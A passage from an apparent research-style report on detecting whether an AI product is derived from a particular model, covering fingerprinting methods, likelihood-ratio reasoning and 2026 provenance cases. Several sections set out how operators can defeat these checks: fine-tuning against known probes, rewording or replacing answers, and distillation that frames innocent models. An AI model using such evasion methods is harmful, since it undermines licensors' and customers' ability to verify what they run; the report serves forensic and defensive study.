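| Phi-4, 14 billion | 82 of 91 (90%) | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 112 of 121 (93%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |

The false positive rate was at most 1.5% for every source model and usually zero. However, the unrelated suspects were all derivatives of the other source models in the study, so the study did not measure how often siblings of M are falsely flagged. Another reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues found that a reduced version did little better than guessing when prompt formats were mixed.

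Surprisingly, quantised models were no easier to find than fine-tuned ones, even though quantisation barely changes the weights. The design of the probes may be the reason. If M gives two words nearly equal probability, even a rounding error can change which one it picks.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to damage in the suspect models. They tested the missed post-trained models on three general benchmarks and compared each with its source. On the benchmark with the largest drop, missed Mistral derivatives scored an average of 22 percentage points below Mistral. For derivatives of the other four original source models, the average drop was 6 to 9 points. A company might accept such a loss in a product that only answers tax questions, so a missed model could still be useful. The figures cover only missed models, so they don't show how much the detected ones had lost.

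### Results by kind of change

A single detection rate doesn't show which changes to a model cause the test to miss it. Nikolić and colleagues' recall of 80–90%, for instance, is an average over models that were popular on Hugging Face, and a company hiding its use of M may have changed M in ways that are uncommon there.

Zhang and colleagues included several kinds of change in their evaluation of Stemma but reported no separate results for them. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 92% of related pairs when M was a pretrained model and 86% when M was an instruction-tuned one. It missed 12 of the 98 related pairs overall. Twelve pairs had a suspect trained on another model's answers, and the published totals don't rule out that Stemma missed all twelve.

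The table shows the AUC that Tong and colleagues report for three methods under each kind of change. All three need access to the suspect's internals. SeedPrints is their own method. ICS compares weights through quantities that don't change when the weights are reordered, and REEF compares the models' internal representations of the same texts.

| Change to the source model | SeedPrints | ICS | REEF |
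|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.873 |
| Small add-ons such as LoRA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Quantisation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| Merging | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.954 |
| Distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 |

These changes have little effect on SeedPrints and ICS. Quantisation weakens REEF more than instruction tuning does, so which changes are hardest depends on the method. An examiner can't assume that a test that works after fine-tuning will also work after quantisation just because quantisation is the smaller change.

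### Long further training

Further training can make a model's origin harder to detect than a typical fine-tune does, because it can involve far more data. Tong and colleagues ran SeedPrints on models derived from Llama 2 7B. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna after 370 million tokens of further training, 0.0005 for Meditron after 48 billion, and 0.002 for Code Llama after 500 billion. All three are below the method's cutoff of 0.01, but the last two are not far below it. ICS missed Code Llama, with a similarity of 0.34 against a cutoff of 0.8.

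The type of data also matters. In a smaller experiment, Tong and colleagues trained a model on web text and then continued its training on either children's stories or computer code. After the code, all four existing methods failed to match the model to its earlier version, while SeedPrints still did. After the stories, one of the four wrongly gave a similarity of 0.95 to an unrelated model that had also continued its training on them. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Tong and colleagues conclude that existing fingerprints are unreliable under large-scale pretraining.

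These experiments used the models' internals, so they don't show how well a black-box test would work. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report separate results for models that had lengthy further training.

The evidence is stronger for the training-order test, which looks for traces of the order in which M saw its data. Kuditipudi and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after 70,000 training steps and tested the same model after 140,000. The p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶. The test also detected the order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data after 544 billion more tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For another OLMo model, after 2.3 trillion more tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, but the test took 256 million tokens of queries, four times as many as for the first OLMo model.

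Ordinary fine-tunes rarely defeated this test. Seven cases had p-values above 10⁻⁸. In the three worst, the models' average loss per token had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so they gave a typical token a probability 4 to 13 times lower than before. These three models and a fourth, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶, have only 1.4 billion parameters each, and small models memorise less of their training data.

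The other three are OLMo models, all with p-values of at most about 10⁻⁵. For two of them, the researchers had only the order of an earlier pass through the data, which leaves a weaker trace. The third was an instruction-tuned model that someone had fine-tuned again. Kuditipudi and colleagues expect that more queries would have lowered the p-values.

Versions of the test that use only existing text are much more fragile. With tiny models, the comparison with retrained twins lost its power once the suspect had trained M on extra text equal in size to 1% of its original training data.

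### Reinforcement learning and large models

Many products now run models that have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a few such models, and reinforcement learning seems to have done little to hide their origin. The p-value for a 12-billion-parameter chat model was about 10⁻⁹⁰ before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 10⁻⁸⁸ after. Two versions of the same OLMo 2 chat model had p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ after reinforcement learning and 2 × 10⁻⁷ after further supervised fine-tuning.

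These may have been short training runs, and the test relies on memorised training data, which reinforcement learning is unlikely to overwrite. The style and first words of answers could change much more. No published experiment seems to have measured how well black-box tests work on models after the long reinforcement learning runs behind current reasoning models. Bruckner's one-word test placed a heavily trained Llama derivative closer to Qwen than to Llama, which suggests they may work poorly.

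There is also little evidence on large models. Stemma's evaluation covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues' covers models of up to 4 billion. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, seems to be the largest source model in any controlled black-box test of derivation, and Kimi K3 is 140 times as large. Larger models may be easier to trace, since training order left clearer traces in the bigger Pythia models, but this extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters.

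### Fine-tuning against the test

A company that knows how a test works can fine-tune M to evade it. Hu and colleagues tried this on derivatives of Llama 3 8B that LLMPrint had detected.

- An attacker who knew the probes and word pairs trained the models to prefer the other word in each pair. LLMPrint then detected none of them.
- Another attacker knew the method, its settings and the opening sentence of the probes, but not the word pairs. This attacker made up new pairs and probes and trained against those. LLMPrint detected 17% of the models.
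- The last attacker knew only the general idea and had to guess the opening sentence and settings. LLMPrint still detected 97%.

Hu and colleagues think the second attacker knows more than is realistic. But they have published their code, opening sentence and default settings, so an examiner who uses the defaults may well face this attacker. Changing the defaults for each case and keeping the new ones secret would help. Zhang and colleagues warn that an operator could alter a model's answers to the public exam questions Stemma uses, and suggest writing private ones.

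### How unknown tuning changes the likelihood ratio

If the derivatives used for calibration differ less from the base model than the suspect's model does, the likelihood ratio can be badly wrong even when the examiner does everything else correctly.

Suppose that unrelated models score 0.4 on average, and that models derived from M score 0.7 after light tuning and 0.55 after heavy tuning. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If μ is the average for derived models, the LR for a score x is

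LR = exp[(μ − 0.4) × (x − (μ + 0.4)/2) / 0.1²]

For a suspect that scores 0.45, calibration on lightly tuned models gives a likelihood ratio of exp(0.3 × −0.1 / 0.01) = e⁻³, or about 0.05. Calibration on heavily tuned models gives exp(0.15 × −0.025 / 0.01), or about 0.69. At even prior odds, the probability that the suspect comes from M is 5% under the first calibration and 41% under the second. The next table adds higher scores.

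| Score | LR, lightly tuned models | LR, heavily tuned models | LR if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 403 | 62 | 233 |

The choice of calibration affects the likelihood ratio at every score, but high scores support derivation under either calibration. A low score is good evidence against light tuning but weak evidence against heavy tuning. If someone tuned M so heavily that its descendants scored like unrelated models, every score would have a likelihood ratio of 1. An examiner should therefore be more cautious about clearing a company on a low score than about reporting a high score as evidence of derivation.

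The last column is a weighted average of the two LRs, which is valid because they have the same denominator. The weights express how likely each amount of tuning is if the company did use M. They depend on facts about the company, such as its budget and the data it owns, so an examiner should not choose them, just as an examiner should not choose the prior odds. It may be better to report both LRs and let the court or customer decide between them.

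Real scores show the same problem. In one of Hu and colleagues' analyses, derived models differed from M on 40% of the word pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Unrelated models differed on 86% on average, presumably because they often produced neither word, and their standard deviation was only 7.5 points. The derived models' scores were about twice as spread out, probably partly because their developers had changed them by different amounts.

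The suspect's behaviour may give some clue to how much it has been tuned. If it still does everything M can do about equally well, it is less likely to have the kind of damage that Hu and colleagues found in missed models. That wouldn't rule out long further training on good data, which can change a model a lot without making it worse.

### More queries do not settle it

A score varies for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, which arises because the examiner asks a limited number of questions and the model may answer randomly. More queries reduce this noise. The second is that models differ, including in how much they have been tuned, and more queries don't reduce that variation.

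Suppose the scores above come from 100 yes-or-no comparisons. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The total standard deviation within each group is 0.1, and because variances add, the real differences between models in a group must have a standard deviation of about 0.087. With 10,000 comparisons, the noise falls to 0.005, but the total falls only to about 0.087. For a score of 0.45, the two LRs become 0.02 and 0.61, which are more than 30 times apart, up from 14. The extra queries make the LR from each calibration more extreme, but they don't show which calibration applies.

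Nikolić and colleagues similarly distinguish errors due to chance from errors due to their test's assumptions. Using more prompts makes the test less likely to miss a real resemblance by chance. But there is no mathematical limit on the errors that come from assumptions, such as the assumption that derived models resemble their parents. Researchers can only measure those errors by trying the test on models whose origins are known.

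More sampling can even increase false positives. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of answers per probe from 100 to 200, LLMPrint's false positive rate for Llama 3 rose from zero to 9.3%. They attribute the increase to chance agreement. Unrelated models may also produce either word so rarely that a slight preference appears only with more sampling, and that preference sometimes matches M's. Whatever the cause, an examiner who changes the number of queries should recalibrate the test.

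The training-order test is an exception. The expected correlation for an independent model is exactly zero, however the suspect was made, so with enough queries the test can detect even a very weak correlation. Similarity tests lack this baseline because the expected similarity between unrelated models is unknown.

### Merges and partial descent

Merging makes derivation a matter of degree. Suppose M and another model, N, are both fine-tunes of a base model B, and a company builds its product on a merge of 10% of M's changes to B and 90% of N's. The company has used M's parameters, so H₁ is true, but the product will probably behave much more like N. Any test that compares the product with both M and N will tend to attribute the product to N.

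LLMPrint detected 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B, or 91%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that it can detect partial copying. However, people usually merge fine-tunes of a common base, so most of the models in these merges were probably also descended from Llama 3. If so, LLMPrint only had to detect the Llama 3 family. A more informative test would use merges containing 10%, 30% and 50% of a particular fine-tune and check for that fine-tune.

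Whether 10% of M matters depends on the dispute. A licence may cover any use of the parameters, while a security team needs to know whether a particular weakness came with them. The examiner can help by stating the smallest share of M that the test would probably detect.

### Distilled models

Researchers use "distillation" for two different situations. In the evaluations of Stemma and SeedPrints, the distilled suspects started from the source model's parameters and then learned from another model's answers. A good test should find these suspects because they are derivatives of M. The term also covers models that have other parameters and learned from M's answers. These are not derivatives, and a good test should distinguish them from models that are. The high AUC for distillation in Tong and colleagues' results is therefore no evidence that SeedPrints can detect models of this second kind.

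Some methods test directly for a student–teacher relationship. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's, whereas someone examining an application usually has the teacher's weights but not the student's. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) requires only black-box access to the student. It measures how the student has shifted relative to a reference model, such as an earlier model of the same family. If a company's new model is much closer to M than its previous one was, M's answers may have been in the training data. The comparison discounts any resemblance the earlier model already had, but it requires a suitable reference model, which may not exist for a product of unknown origin.

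Other methods rely on a watermark, a slight statistical bias in word choice that the teacher's owner adds in advance. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermarked teacher wrote 512-token continuations of 40,000 text openings, and a Llama 3 student fine-tuned on them picked up the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for such students through an API and finds that the evidence weakens if the student's developer rewrites the teacher's answers before training or fine-tunes the student further, or if the examiner asks about subjects outside the distillation data. These methods don't work if M's developer released it without a watermark.

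As a control in the watermark experiment, the researchers distilled a student from an unwatermarked copy of the same teacher. Such students triggered the test slightly more often than the intended 1%, so *WoE Wrote It?* recommends including them when setting the threshold. An examiner testing for derivation from M should likewise include some models distilled from unrelated teachers among the comparison models.

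A shared teacher is a particular concern because M and the suspect may resemble each other if both learned from a third model's answers, even if neither developer used anything from the other. H₂ would then be true, but the resemblance would look like derivation if the comparison models had not learned from that teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* points out that candidate teachers may also have learned from each other. The effect can be large, as Sun and colleagues found when they fine-tuned two unrelated models on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

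### Who copied whom?

Similarity is symmetric, so the examiner needs other evidence to tell whether the suspect comes from M, M comes from the suspect, or both have a common ancestor. M's public release date can rule out some of these possibilities. If answers that a customer saved before that date already show the same resemblance, the released version of M can't explain it. A resemblance that first appears after the release is less conclusive, because the application may have switched to a sibling of M that came out at about the same time.

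The training-order test can indicate which of two models descends from the other. A Pythia model at step 140,000 carries traces of the order of the first 70,000 steps, but the model at step 70,000 can't carry traces of the order of data it hadn't yet seen. If the suspect carries traces of the data order from the last part of M's training, it can't be an ancestor of M, or a sibling that branched off before that part began. It could still be a student of M. The traces may also be too faint to detect if M saw little data after the branching point.

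## Does the test still work when outputs are paraphrased or disguised?

An operator can hide a model without retraining it, by changing its answers before the customer sees them. A second model might reword every answer or replace some of them. People have long disguised their writing in similar ways, and experiments give some idea of how well such disguises work.

### Writers who hide their style

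Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, collected at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing from each of 45 people, who also wrote two new pieces of about 500 words each. For the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. For the second, they read an extract from *The Road* and then narrated their day in the style of its author, Cormac McCarthy. Most of them knew nothing about the analysis of style, and the task took them about an hour.

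The researchers then used three classifiers to pick the author of each piece from groups of 5 to 40 candidates. With 40 candidates, the best classifier identified the author of ordinary writing about 82% of the time. When writers had hidden their style, two of the classifiers did no better than guessing and the best one did only somewhat better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The best classifier, which used 557 features, made this mistake about half as often as the others.

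These results probably exaggerate the effect of disguise. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the study with new writers and added a control group that made no attempt at disguise. With ten candidates, a standard classifier identified 37% of the control group, 22% of the imitators and 14% of those who hid their style. Guessing would identify 10%. Much of the drop in the original study may therefore have come from the change of task, since a description of a neighbourhood differs from an essay or a work report even without any disguise. The new figures are rough because each group had only 17 to 27 writers.

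An experiment on disguised applications needs a similar control. The examiner should run the same probes on the same application with and without the disguise, because unusual probes may lower the score on their own.

Brennan and colleagues also tried machine translation from English into German, Japanese or both, and back. After the longest chain of translations, the accuracy of the classifier that relied on word choice fell only from about 85% to 75%, though the text was badly garbled. One sentence from *The Road* came back as "You are dead, that there always is set".

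Translation software has improved since then. In an example from Wang's 2023 survey, translating a text into German and back changed only a handful of words, but the classifier then ranked the true author third out of 17 instead of first. In the 2026 replication, translation also helped to hide authors, though less than deliberate disguise did. A current language model can reword text much more freely than either method, and can do so for every answer an application gives.

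### The Starbuck case

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote emails in her name. In *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Roemling and Grieve (2024) explain how semicolons helped to expose him. He used few in his own emails, but he had apparently noticed that Debbie used them often, and he used even more than she did when he wrote as her. A simple count would therefore have favoured Debbie as the author. But the semicolons in the disputed emails appeared in the grammatical positions where Jamie used them. He had apparently not noticed how Debbie used hers.

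The case suggests that an analyst should look at how a writer uses a feature as well as how often. A test based on frequency alone may help an impostor, although the hapax correction of Barlow and colleagues would limit how much he gains by repeating one habit. Someone testing a model can't rely on slips like Jamie's, however. Jamie could imitate only the habits he noticed, but a second model that rewords an answer can replace habits that no person would notice.

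Disguise is also a risky hypothesis because it can explain almost any result. The emails had too many semicolons, which suggested that somebody was imitating Debbie, but too few would also have suggested that she hadn't written them. Grant and Grieve, the two analysts in the case, divided the work and restricted which texts Grieve saw, so that his expectations would influence his analysis less (*The Starbuck Case*, 2022). They think such measures can reduce confirmation bias but perhaps never remove it.

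Someone who suspects that an application runs M could make the same mistake by treating a high score as a sign of derivation and a low one as a sign of disguise. They could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which results would count as evidence of disguise and which as evidence against the use of M.

### Two authors in one answer

Wang's conditions for feasible authorship identification include that the text has a single author and that nobody has thoroughly edited it. If M drafts an answer and a second model rewords it, the text has two authors and violates both conditions.

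In the dispute over the $50 billion arbitration award, Grant and Coulthard used the literary scholar Harold Love's distinction between executive authors, who compose the wording, and precursory authors, whose earlier work the text draws on. When a second model rewords M's drafts, M is closer to a precursory author. The Dutch appeal court cared mainly about whether the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text, whoever drafted it. This test is meant to establish whether the application runs M, so H₁ is true even if none of M's wording reaches the customer.

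An unrelated model may instead work out the answer, with M only polishing it. H₁ is still true, but the style will point to M and the mistakes to the other model, so a test based on mistakes would probably miss M.

A company may rewrite its application's answers to give them a consistent tone, translate them, or remove unsafe content, so rewriting alone isn't a sign of bad faith.

### Why rewriting can't add evidence

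A rewriter that treats any given draft the same way under H₁ and H₂ can't raise the expected log LR. Let x be the draft and y the text the examiner sees. The application produces x with probability p₁(x) under H₁ and p₂(x) under H₂. The rewriter turns x into y with probability w(y | x), which is the same under both hypotheses. For simplicity, assume every draft is possible under both.

1. Someone who saw both the draft and the final text would calculate

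   p₁(x) w(y | x) / [p₂(x) w(y | x)] = p₁(x) / p₂(x)

   The rewriter's probabilities cancel, so this is just the LR of the draft. Seeing y as well as x adds nothing.

2. The examiner sees only y, which could have come from several drafts, so the LR is

   LR(y) = Σₓ p₁(x) w(y | x) / Σₓ p₂(x) w(y | x)

   Turned upside down, 1/LR(y) is an average of 1/LR(x) over those drafts. The weight of each draft is its probability given y and H₁.

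3. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 100, for example, the base-10 logarithm of the average is 1.70 and the average of the logarithms is 1. Therefore −log LR(y) is at least as large as the average of −log LR(x), which means that log LR(y) is at most the average log LR of the drafts behind it.

4. This holds for every y. Averaged over all the answers that the application would give under H₁, the log LR after rewriting is therefore at most what it was before.

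This is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped shows that rewriting can't strengthen the expected evidence for H₂ when H₂ is true.

The inequality holds on average, so rewriting may still make a particular answer stronger evidence. It also assumes that the examiner calculates the LRs correctly. Content masking, a form of rewriting by the examiner, removes information, yet it made LambdaG more accurate on all twelve collections of texts, possibly because LambdaG would otherwise have treated information about the subject matter as information about the author.

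The proof doesn't apply if the rewriting depends on which hypothesis is true. If only companies that secretly use M reworded their answers, signs of rewording would be evidence for H₁. In practice these signs are probably weak evidence, since other companies have ordinary reasons to reword theirs.

### How much evidence can replacement remove?

Suppose that M gives a certain answer to each of a set of questions 60% of the time, and that unrelated models give it 20% of the time. Each match multiplies the LR by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the questions are independent and the application runs M, the expected base-10 log LR per query is

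0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = 0.286 − 0.120 = 0.166

About 24 queries are then enough for an expected log LR of 4, which corresponds to an LR of 10,000.

Now suppose the operator replaces half of the answers with answers typical of unrelated models. The match rate drops to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. An examiner who knows this will use factors of 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a match and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a non-match, which give an expected log LR of 0.045 per query. Reaching a total log LR of 4 takes about 88 queries.

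An examiner who doesn't know about the replacement will still use factors of 3 and 0.5. The matches and mismatches then almost cancel:

0.4 × log 3 + 0.6 × log 0.5 = 0.191 − 0.181 = 0.010

If the operator replaces three quarters of the answers, the match rate is 30% and this sum becomes −0.068. The evidence then points away from M, even though M still generates a quarter of the answers. The last column of the table shows the LR corresponding to the expected log LR.

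| Share of answers replaced | Match rate | Queries needed if the examiner knows the share | LR after 24 queries if the examiner is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24 | about 10,000 |
| Half | 40% | 88 | 1.8 |
| Three quarters | 30% | 327 | 0.024 |

For the unaware examiner, the evidence starts to favor the wrong hypothesis once the operator replaces about 53% of the answers. An LR of 0.024 is fairly strong evidence for that hypothesis, and more queries would lower the LR further, to about one in a million after 88.

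An examiner who suspects replacement but doesn't know its extent can calculate an LR for each row of the table and average the three. The average is at least a third of the LR for the true share, so not knowing the share lowers the base-10 log of the LR by at most 0.48. If the operator has replaced half of the answers, about 11 extra queries make up for this loss.

These calculations assume that every unrelated model matches M's answers 20% of the time, but real models vary. If a few unrelated models match 40% of the time, no number of queries of this kind will distinguish them from an application that runs M and replaces half of its answers. Replacing answers brings the application's match rate closer to those of unrelated models, so a good set of comparison models becomes more important.

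### Choices and mistakes

Rewording is less harmful than replacement if the test looks only at which answer the model chose. The proof shows that rewriting loses no evidence when all the drafts that could lead to the same final text have the same likelihood ratio. A test of choices gives every wording of "the answer is B" the same ratio, so a rewriter that keeps the B doesn't affect the result.

In the example, suppose M also starts half of its answers with "Certainly", unrelated models start 10% of theirs this way, and the opening doesn't depend on the choice. The opening adds 0.22 to the expected log LR per answer, for a total of 0.39, so about 10 queries are enough to reach 4. If a second model rewords every opening but keeps the choices, it removes the 0.22 and leaves the 0.17 from the choices, so the examiner needs 24 queries.

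Stemma, which counts how many of M's unusual exam mistakes a suspect repeats, is a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues ran each of seven instruction-tuned models under its default settings and 11 variations. The variations included a long safety-oriented system prompt, an instruction to act as a teacher, one or three retrieved passages placed before the question, and sampling temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. The table shows the share of related pairs that each method found at a 1% false positive rate.

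| Method | All source models | Instruction-tuned source models only |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Next-token agreement | 22.6% | 45.2% |
| ZeroPrint | 20.8% | 60.7% |
| LLMmap | 11.3% | 45.2% |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, 77 of the 84 related pairs compare a model with itself under different settings, yet next-token agreement missed more than half of the related pairs. Changes in the prompt and sampling settings can evidently greatly affect the first word of an answer while leaving most of the model's mistakes unchanged.

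Stemma did slightly better here than in the main evaluation, where it found 87.8% of related pairs. But this evaluation used only seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, whereas the main one included models that other developers had fine-tuned, merged or quantised. The better result therefore doesn't mean that system prompts make models easier to recognise.

The results also pool all the variations. Stemma missed 11 of the 168 related pairs, and each variation accounts for 14 of those pairs, so based on the published totals, a single variation could have caused every miss. The standard settings limit each answer to 16 tokens. If this limit applied here too, the models had almost no room to reason when answering the two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

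Zhang and colleagues didn't test what happens when another model rewrites the answers. Stemma should still work when the rewording preserves the choice, but a second model may also check the answer and correct it. Suppose it corrects half of all mistakes, whichever model made them. In the example, the match rates fall from 60% to 30% and from 20% to 10%. An examiner who knows this needs about 60 queries instead of 24. One who doesn't will treat a match rate of 30% as evidence against M, as in the case where the operator replaced three quarters of the answers. A company may add such a check simply to make its product more accurate.

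### Operators who try to evade the test

Zhang and colleagues exclude suspects that adapt to the test. They assume that the operator may know how Stemma works in general, but doesn't know which questions the examiner will ask and doesn't detect, filter or alter the answers to them. The 93.5% detection rate therefore applies only to operators who don't try to evade the test.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten other recently proposed fingerprinting schemes. They defeated eight completely and two partly, while keeping the models useful. Stemma is newer than that study, so its resistance to deliberate evasion remains an open question.

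Trying to disguise outputs can itself leave evidence, as it did in the Starbuck case. Suppose that unrelated models agree with M on half of a set of questions with two possible answers. If a suspect application agrees with M on only 5 out of 100, that is as unlikely to happen by chance as agreement on 95. The operator may have deliberately steered the application away from M's answers, which would require knowing them. That would not prove that the application runs M, since anyone can download M and see how it answers.

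If an application's output reads like model N's but repeats M's unusual mistakes, N may be rewording M's drafts, or M may have been fine-tuned on N's answers. M is involved in both cases, so a licensor may not need to know which is true.

### When an innocent model resembles M

Brennan and colleagues call imitation a "framing" attack because it can direct suspicion at an innocent person. Their participants successfully imitated McCarthy after reading 2,500 words of his writing. A model distilled from millions of M's answers may pick up habits that no human imitator would notice, possibly including M's mistakes. It could therefore score highly without being a derivative.

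Even a few such models can greatly weaken a positive result. Stemma's main evaluation implies an LR of about 88 for a score above the threshold. Suppose 5% of the products that don't use M's parameters run a model trained on M's answers, and 80% of these score above the threshold. The false positive rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95%, and the LR falls to about 18. At prior odds of 1 to 20, the probability that the product uses M's parameters falls from 81% to 47%.

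Zhang and colleagues give no separate figures for unrelated models that learned from the source model's answers. Their list includes a Mistral model that, judging by its name, learned from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5. Two of the seven lineages are Qwen2.5 models, so this Mistral model's scores against them would give a first indication of the problem. But one such model is too few to estimate an error rate, and its teacher was only related to the source models in the test, not one of them.

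If a customer has paid for M, the provider could save money by serving a smaller model trained to imitate it. The customer's test would then find M's characteristic answers in an application that doesn't run M. A test that looks for derivatives is poorly suited here, since the customer wants M itself.

An accuser can also create a false match by choosing the questions dishonestly. Suppose an unrelated application shares 20% of M's mistakes. An accuser who tries 200 questions that M gets wrong will find about 40 on which the application makes the same mistake. A report that mentioned only those 40 would show perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could misuse Stemma to support false claims, and that false positives can cause legal and reputational harm. An examiner can guard against such selection by fixing the questions before querying the suspect and reporting all the answers.

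### What does a failed test show?

A score below the threshold is evidence against the use of M only to the extent that the test was likely to detect M. In Stemma's main evaluation, 12.2% of related pairs and about 99% of unrelated pairs scored below the threshold, so the likelihood ratio for such a score was 0.12. This ratio does not account for the possibility that outputs were disguised.

Let d be the probability that a company using M disguises it so well that it scores like an unrelated model. Then

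P(below threshold | H₁) = (1 − d) × 0.122 + d × 0.99

The table shows how d changes the value of both results. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| Probability of effective disguise, d | LR if the score is above the threshold | LR if it is below | Probability of H₁ after a score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 20% | 70 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 50% | 44 | 0.56 | 36% |
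| 90% | 10 | 0.91 | 48% |

Disguise weakens both positive and negative results, but it weakens negative ones much more. Even at d = 50%, a positive result still multiplies the odds by 44, while a negative one barely halves them. If disguise is very likely, a negative result provides almost no evidence about whether the company uses M.

The value of d depends on the company's motives and skills, and the examiner may know very little about either. A company is unlikely to disguise the model if it doesn't suspect that anyone might test its product. It has a stronger motive once the licensor's lawyers have written to it, so answers saved before the dispute may be more useful than new ones.

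A test can also fail because the application refuses to answer, as a bank's chatbot may when given exam questions about chemistry. Stemma counts every unreadable answer as a mismatch, so a chatbot that always refused would score zero, whichever model it ran. The LR for that result should be close to 1, not 0.12. An examiner should report how many answers were readable and treat a test with few readable answers as inconclusive.

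The examiner can check how informative a negative result is by running M behind a similar system prompt and rewriter and applying the same test. If the test detects M in only 30% of these trials, with a false positive rate of 1%, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. If the prior probability that the application uses M is 50%, a negative result would reduce it only to 41%.

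## What can an examiner report about a real application?

In three cases from 2026, outsiders used a line in a configuration file, a pair of parameter counts and an internal model name to work out which open-weight model a new model came from.

### How three base models came to light

On 17 March, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and presented it as the largest high-performance model developed in Japan. The model card (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used for each token, and credits "the open-source community" without naming a base model. According to *中国模型，全球底座* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, developers found the entry "deepseek_v3" within hours in the configuration file, which software reads before loading the weights. Rakuten had also replaced the licence file of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its own.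 It later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

The configuration entry alone would not have settled the question, because it names an architecture, and a company can train its own model with another company's architecture. 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, reports that the US company Thinking Machines did much the same with Inkling, which largely follows DeepSeek-V3's design but isn't built on a Chinese model. Rakuten's copyright notice is better evidence. The weights were also public, so anyone could have compared them with DeepSeek's, but Huxiu's account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

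The second case began in early September, when someone claimed on X that HUMAIN M3, a model from a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion parameters and used 23 billion per token, the same figures that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gives for its own M3. The person who made the claim then conceded that the model was based on MiniMax's.

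Huxiu treats the claim as official, but 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026) attributes it to a Saudi user of X. HUMAIN's own announcement, carried by GDN Online, described a model that HUMAIN had commissioned and MiniMax had delivered, based on MiniMax-M3 and further trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic content. HUMAIN may therefore never have tried to hide the model's origin.

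The third case is Composer 2, a programming model that the code-editor company Cursor released in March. Developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the service's responses, which suggested that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose Kimi K2.5 after testing its coding knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's internal code. The team then continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning.

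None of these accounts mentions a comparison of the models' answers, and such a comparison might not have worked. HUMAIN M3 had at least twice as much further training as Code Llama, whose origin SeedPrints barely detected even with access to the model's internals. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot.

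### A case in which behaviour mattered

In a case from October, behavioural evidence did help test whether a provider was serving the model it advertised. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several providers may offer the same open model. Using a method similar to Bruckner's, Parikh asked for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and found which of 94 known models was most likely to give those answers. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model. One that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 31B instead, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94.

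Parikh then asked the endpoint for its name, and it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts. The token counts on its bills were stronger evidence, because models split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, it charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as providers of Gemma 4. Maverick's counts for those messages are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and five days later the endpoint was no longer in OpenRouter's listings.

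Another mismatch was probably harmless. An endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but other providers' K2.5 endpoints did too when Parikh turned off reasoning mode. The remaining two mismatches are unresolved. A behavioural mismatch is a good reason to investigate a provider, but not enough to accuse it of substitution.

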